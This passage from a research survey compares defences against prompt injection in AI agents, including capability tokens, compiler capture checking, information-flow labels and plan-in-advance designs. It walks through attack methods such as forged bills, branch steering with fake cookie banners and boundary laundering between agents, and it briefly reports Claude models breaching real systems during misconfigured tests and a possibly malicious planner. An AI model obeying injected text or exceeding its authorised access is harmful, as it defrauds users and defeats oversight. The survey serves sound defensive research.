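*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires an agent to hold authority for a call and also checks where the call's arguments came from. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for that action on that resource, and a gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance. The declared purpose only ties the token to one of the uses that the policy allows. It isn't evidence of good intent, because a manipulated model would declare whatever purpose got the token issued.

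An agent can pass a token on to a helper under a strict rule. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further times that somebody may delegate the token. A helper's token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The helper can therefore never make more calls than its parent or keep the token for longer. Because d falls at every step, the chain of delegation has to end. This is a limited form of attenuation, because the action and resource have to stay the same. Under this rule, an agent with a token for a whole folder cannot delegate access to just one file in it. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, by contrast, a parent could remove some of the rights before passing a capability on.

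The tokens are strings of text, and Miller and colleagues conceded that capabilities of this kind could leak along with ordinary data. AgentCap checks which agent presents the token, so a copy is useless to any other agent. But that check relies on identity, which capability systems were meant to avoid. The agent also picks an action and then asks for authority to carry it out, whereas Hardy's compiler would receive its authority from the user along with the request. Security therefore depends mainly on the engine's decision to issue the token.

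For sensitive arguments, the engine's decision depends on labels. The policy marks the recipient of a payment as "bound" and marks fields such as free text in a transaction record as untrusted. The engine refuses the payment if the proposed recipient appears only in untrusted fields. If the user's request also contains the recipient, the payment can go ahead.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to 0.00%, while utility without attacks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 45.63% to 5.09% and utility fell by 3.1 points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, and they turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which may help explain why so many attacks worked on a fairly recent model. They fixed the policies before the runs but wrote them after reading the benchmark's user tasks. Developers whose users can ask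 for anything can't read the requests in advance, so their policies would probably block more legitimate ones.

They sort the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o into three groups:

- The attacker wanted the agent to say something, not to call a tool, and AgentCap only checks tool calls.
- The attacker chose an argument that the policy had not marked as bound.
- The argument was bound, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy had not labelled.

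Only the first group is outside AgentCap's intended scope. The other two are policy mistakes made before the engine signs the token, so signing cannot correct them.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. By default the score starts at 0.8, and a refused call cuts it by 30%, to 0.56. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and at the default recovery rate an agent would need 79 normal calls to return to 0.8. With these settings, an injection could block a legitimate payment by provoking one refusal, although utility under attack barely fell in the GPT-5.4 test.

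### Capabilities that a compiler tracks

A persuaded agent often does harm by combining two actions that are harmless separately, such as reading a secret and writing to a public file. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, let an agent hold both capabilities but prevent it from combining them. In their system, TACIT, the agent acts by writing Scala programs. Before a program runs, the compiler uses a technique called capture checking to determine which capabilities each part can reach.

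The compiler records the answer in the type of each value. A function of type `String -> String` takes text, returns text and can reach no capabilities. If a function also uses a file `f`, its type is `String ->{f} String`. TACIT puts sensitive data in a container called `Classified`, and the agent can process the contents only through a method, `map`, that accepts functions of the first type. For example:

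```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)           // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })       // rejected
```

Both functions return text, but the second also writes the secret to `f`. The compiler rejects the program because `f` appears in that function's type, regardless of whether the agent holds a capability to `f` or how persuasive the injection was. The result of an accepted `map` stays inside a `Classified` container. When the agent prints it, the user sees the contents, but the agent sees only asterisks.

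The same method limits how long the agent can keep a capability. TACIT gives the agent access to a folder only within a block of code, and the compiler rejects the program if the block's result could still reach the folder. This check happens before the program runs, whereas Miller's caretaker ends access by closing a gate while the program runs.

`Classified` brings capabilities close to labels again, because it is in effect a secrecy label with two levels. The compiler enforces it by checking what the code can reach, whereas CaMeL checks the data as it moves. Odersky and colleagues accept that injected text can still influence the agent, and their guarantee covers only what the resulting code can do.

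They tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, using 120 combinations of a user task and an injection, plus 11 requests that were themselves malicious. No secrets reached the output of either model. This mainly confirms that the implementation works, since the design keeps the agent from ever seeing the secrets. Without the container, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two of its 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The task completion rates are more informative. With TACIT, the models still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the user tasks, including some that involved the secrets, such as summarising a classified incident report. TACIT sends that text to a separate trusted model.

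On AgentDojo, one attack counted as successful. The user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and the agent made it but quoted reviews that recommended another. AgentDojo's check looked for the second hotel's name. Odersky and colleagues compare the share of user tasks completed with figures from the CaMeL paper:

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
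| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

They describe the two systems as comparable, which is generous to TACIT. Its completion rate was 28.5 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on workspace tasks with o4-mini-high and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. The large exception is CaMeL with Gemini, which failed nearly all travel tasks.

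These experiments also bear on Miller's remark that a strict checker rejects too much correct code unless the author has learned to satisfy it. Models can often do so without special training, by reading the compiler's errors and trying again. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing checked Scala than with ordinary tool calls, and at most 8% of their programs needed a retry. Zhao and colleagues had less success with LACUNA, which builds on the same compiler. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of τ²-bench tasks with it and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, a substantial gap, though they describe the results as "on par". On the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs written by a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

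### Losing authority by reading

The Haskell system TypeGuard supports capabilities and labels in one language. Its developers, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, now call it ELBA in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

Its file capabilities are close to Miller's definition. To read a file, a program needs a value of type `Path`, which represents authority over part of the file system. Given a `Path` called `root`, it can form `root // "input.txt"` and read that file. It cannot read `"/etc/passwd"`, because that is only a name, and the compiler rejects a name where a `Path` is required. The program also cannot use `root` to reach files outside that folder, because the `//` operation rejects any result outside it.

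To control information flow, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels the running program as well as data. When a program reads an untrusted page, its label drops to the level of that page, and any later action that requires more trust fails. This limits the harm if an attacker's text persuades a model to misuse its tools, because a model that has read the text can no longer use the tools that require more trust. An agent that needs information from the page can send a sub-agent to read it. The sub-agent returns a sealed result, which the main agent can pass on without opening.

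Current models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks even with ELBA's policies off, so Zhou and colleagues built a harsher test. Whenever a sub-agent read an injection, they replaced its instructions with the attacker's, so that persuasion always succeeded. They ran 735 attacks against each of four models:

| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
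|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

This is better evidence for a defence than most AgentDojo results, because it does not depend on how susceptible the models are to injected instructions. It covers only one setting and five attack goals, but within them the policies blocked every attack. With the policies in place, the agents also failed between a third and 44% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. TACIT's container restricts only data marked as secret, whereas ELBA's labels restrict everything an agent does after reading a stranger's message. Much of the work in Slack consists of reading messages and acting on them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such policies to decide when to ask the user. Calls that pass could go ahead without a prompt,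 and a person would review only those the policy refuses.

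## What correct enforcement leaves open

An attacker can still get an agent to do harm even if every label is accurate, every policy runs as its author intended and nobody can forge a capability. The user may have asked the agent to follow a document that the attacker wrote, or the attacker may steer the agent into a harmful branch of its plan. In a team of agents, text that one agent handled safely can reach another as an instruction. All of these designs also require that the model that writes the plan and the people who configure the system be trustworthy.

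### Tasks that hand control to a document

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, a strict policy blocks the payment, and a looser one lets a forged bill through. The real account number and the forged one have the same label, so a rule based on labels must accept both or refuse both.

Garby and colleagues report that both successful attacks in Randori's 1,296 attacked runs were repeats of a single case. The user asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. With endorsement disabled, the attack failed, but the agent could not make an honest payment from a file either. One of the two successful attacks in the CaMeL paper's evaluation was the same payment case, which CaMeL's developers place outside their threat model. Stopping it would require a person or program to read the payment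 request and find it suspicious, and CaMeL does not use that kind of detection.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the same limit in SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. SA-CUA can read a number from an untrusted page and report it to the user, but it cannot use the number in an action, because every check needs evidence from outside the page and there is none. It therefore fails a task that an undefended agent completes.

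If the user has paid the plumber before, a trusted record of past payments could confirm the account number. Otherwise the user can supply it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, which prompts the user for any such value before it commits to a plan. This is safe as long as the user doesn't copy the number from the forged bill, but the user then has to do part of the job they wanted to delegate.

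If the agent needs only a judgement from the document, restricting the answer to a short list limits the damage, as with the email categories that LLMbda can endorse. In an example from *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never opens them. A separate program gives each report to a fresh model with no project files or network access, asks it one question, and reduces the reply to one of three words. A malicious report can change only which word the agent receives, provided timing and failures reveal nothing more. This protection is lost if the agent also opens the report itself, because it will then read the injected instruction.

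It is hard to say how many tasks are of this kind. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu et al., 2026) cites an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The analysis found that a program written in advance could handle 81% of the tasks without a model reading any data, given a complete set of trusted website operations. The other 19% needed a model only to interpret text, and no task required the agent to take new instructions from what it read. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) finds that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need any planning during the run.

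Li and colleagues think this makes existing benchmarks too easy for defences like CaMeL. They wrote 60 tasks that each require planning during the run and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 60%. This is strong evidence that CaMeL cannot do such tasks, at least with models as old as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is weak evidence of how often users ask for such tasks, because Li and colleagues designed every task to have these features.

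A planner can prepare for some third-party instructions by writing a branch for each, such as logging in if the page requires it. Enough of these branches would defeat the purpose of a fixed plan. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the text in the file determined which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way, although the agent never left its plan.

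### Steering an agent between planned branches

A computer-use agent works through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting as CaMeL-NOVA. The planner writes the whole program before the agent observes the screen, so it needs many branches to cover possibilities such as a cookie banner covering the page or a browser already being open. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The program then follows the branch for the yes or no answer. CaMeL-NOVA's plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in CaMeL-NOVA's plans are fallbacks that don't run in any given attempt.

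These branches make the agent vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker changes what the vision model reports so the program takes a branch the attacker prefers. For example, an advertisement might imitate a cookie banner. The plan already contains a routine for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website. The attacker has added no instruction, and control-flow integrity still holds.

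CaMeL usually guards against bad values with a policy on the tool call. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but `click(x, y)` contains only two coordinates. The same click might close a banner or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is on the screen, and the agent learns that from the model the attacker is trying to fool. Foerster and colleagues tried checking that model's answers against the page's underlying code and against a second model. The first check stopped the fake banner in one advertising format but not in another. The second had trouble rejecting fake banners without also rejecting legitimate pages, and it failed against advertisements with subtly altered pixels.

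Agents also complete far fewer tasks when they must plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete. CaMeL-NOVA completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when it had five attempts at each task. The paper's headline figure, that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, therefore applies in practice only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded and failed attempts do no harm. The second condition is doubtful if one of the steps is a payment.

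COBRA, published in October 2026, checks the web requests that clicks produce instead of the clicks themselves. Before the agent sees any page, the planner writes a branching program and then lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. If a branch allows a payment of $40, a proxy blocks a request to pay $80, no matter where the agent clicked. Nested branches add further restrictions, and a branch's permissions end when the agent leaves it, so least authority applies to each branch separately.

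Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to test it, with 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in medication doses. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against a standard agent and in 89.5% against a plain two-model design. None of 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the two-model design's utility on tasks without attacks. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 55% to 100% of that group's attacks succeeded, so COBRA's checks accounted for much of the result.

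However, the zero means only that no harmful action broke the constraints in force at the time, which is how STEER-Bench defines a successful attack. An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, as long as the resulting action stays within that branch's constraints. COBRA limits what an attacker can achieve by steering the agent, but how much that helps depends on how tightly the planner set the constraints.

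They also depend on how much information COBRA has about each website. Zingrillo and colleagues first ran COBRA on WASP, another group's benchmark, with only a list of permitted sites. It blocked all 5 attacks that contacted a different site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. In one of these, the user wanted to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for sharing code, and the injection was meant to add an access key to a repository there. When COBRA was given approved descriptions of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of free text in an otherwise permitted request, and COBRA does not check that meaning.

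Websites rarely publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that can draft them. Its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks, but a person has to review them. COBRA also cannot enforce a limit on a price that appears on the screen but not in the request. COBRA's 97% is relative to a design that had already lost utility. On a version of OSWorld with extra tools, an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of tasks in up to five attempts, compared with 38.8% for COBRA with the same model.

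Chow and colleagues' agent, Baya, avoids clicks almost entirely. For each website, they prepared a set of named operations, such as `search_products(query)`, and Baya writes its program using only those. Averaged across three models, Baya completed 77.8% of WebArena tasks. A conventional agent completed 55.1% with only a browser and 66.7% when it could also use the site's operations. None of the WASP attacks succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% succeeded against the conventional agent with only a browser and 16.2% against the one that also had the operations. When operations have clear names and documented results, planning in advance may not reduce utility.

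But Chow and colleagues built these interfaces by hand. One forum's own programming interface covered only a third of the benchmark's tasks on that site, so they had to automate the missing operations. Automating the whole process could let an injection on a website corrupt the planner's trusted list of operations. Baya is also slower than the conventional agents, averaging 327 seconds compared with their 60 and 87. Chow and colleagues set out to prevent only the hijacking of plans, so their threat model excludes a dishonest seller who tricks Baya's text-reading model into identifying a counterfeit as the product the user wanted.

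### Secure agents in an insecure team

Controlling every branch of one agent's plan does not control what happens when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which an orchestrator divides the work between a database agent and a notification agent that can send email and Slack messages. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL, without policies. The user asked the team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, but the database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address.

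The database agent fetched the records without its planner reading them. The orchestrator's planner did not read them either, because it had already written a program to summarise the result and pass it on. The last line of that program looked roughly like this:

```python
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. Its planner therefore read the summary, including the attacker's instruction, and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Each agent had followed its own plan correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

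They prove that the problem is general for teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools. Assume that a user can ask any agent to run a tool and return the result, and can also ask it to use one tool's result in a request to another. Now take any team of at least two agents in which some agent, A, has a tool that returns untrusted data. There are two cases:

- If A has an agent below it, a user can ask A to run the tool and put the result in its instruction to that agent.
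- If A has an agent above it, a user can ask that agent to call A, take the result and put it in a second instruction to A.

Either way, some agent's planner receives untrusted data as an instruction, so the team lacks control-flow integrity. The proof shows that a vulnerable request always exists, but other requests may be safe. Running CaMeL on each agent still stops attacks that have to hijack an agent directly. In one test, such an attack used public data to try to make a database agent open a private database, and it failed in all five trials.

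The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie via Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The receiving planner reads only `message`. Its program can fetch the summary by name at run time without showing the planner the contents. The interpreter refuses any call whose `message` depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator's planner cannot combine the channels by mistake. Variables keep their labels when passed between agents, so a policy at the receiving agent can consider where the data originally came from.

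To measure this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, creating MultiAgentDojo. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
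| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL on individual agents used boundary laundering. But there were only about nine of these in 4,745 runs, so the benchmark leaves multi-CaMeL little to improve on. The proof and the job-applicant attack are better reasons to use it. The injections came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the team passed messages would probably do better. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task success rate only slightly, by a further 3.2 percentage points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

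Multi-CaMeL does not stop branch steering, because a tool's result can still determine which of two prewritten requests the orchestrator sends. It also covers only teams of agents arranged as a tree. Agents that share memory or message each other freely may have no clear boundary between instructions and data.

The notification agent was a confused deputy, using its own power to send email on behalf of whoever wrote the database entry. For this request, Miller's approach would give it only a capability to message Julie on Slack. The injection could still have rewritten the agent's plan, but the agent could not have sent the email. The two protections work well together because multi-CaMeL keeps the attacker's text away from the planner, and a narrow capability limits the harm if some of it gets through.

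### Trusting the planner and the configuration

In these designs the planner never reads the attacker's text, but it is still a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Commenting on CaMeL, Miller distinguished a fallible author of code from a malicious one. A fallible planner might occasionally endorse a value it should have left untrusted. Such mistakes may be rare, and an attacker who cannot influence the planner has to wait for one. A malicious planner, perhaps one with a flaw from its training, could deliberately endorse the attacker's account number without any injection. In COBRA, the same model writes the program and the limits on each branch, so it could write limits that permit the harm it intends.

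Garby and colleagues point out that an LLMbda plan with no endorsements cannot get past the checks in the tool library, even if an attacker completely controls the model that wrote it. But nothing prevents an overly permissive planner from endorsing every untrusted value it uses.

One proposed restriction would block the endorsement of any value that depends on an earlier endorsement, to prevent a chain of small decisions from adding up to a large one. It would still have allowed the payments to the attacker in Randori's two failures, because each account number needed only one endorsement.

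A better defense against a malicious planner is to set some limits that it cannot change. The single-payment capability would do this if the user or trusted code created it. The planner could then misuse it only by paying at the wrong time or paying the wrong amount within its limit.

People can also get the configuration wrong. If a developer labels incoming email as trusted, even a flawless interpreter will let an injected address through. Baya's planner runs in a sandbox without network access or credentials, which protects the user only if the sandbox is really cut off from the network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the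 internet.

Starting a program with no network access and granting each connection separately would make such mistakes easier to spot, although someone could still grant the wrong one. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that Lampson's confinement problem becomes harder as agents become more strategic, because listing the known covert channels and limiting their capacity may no longer be enough.
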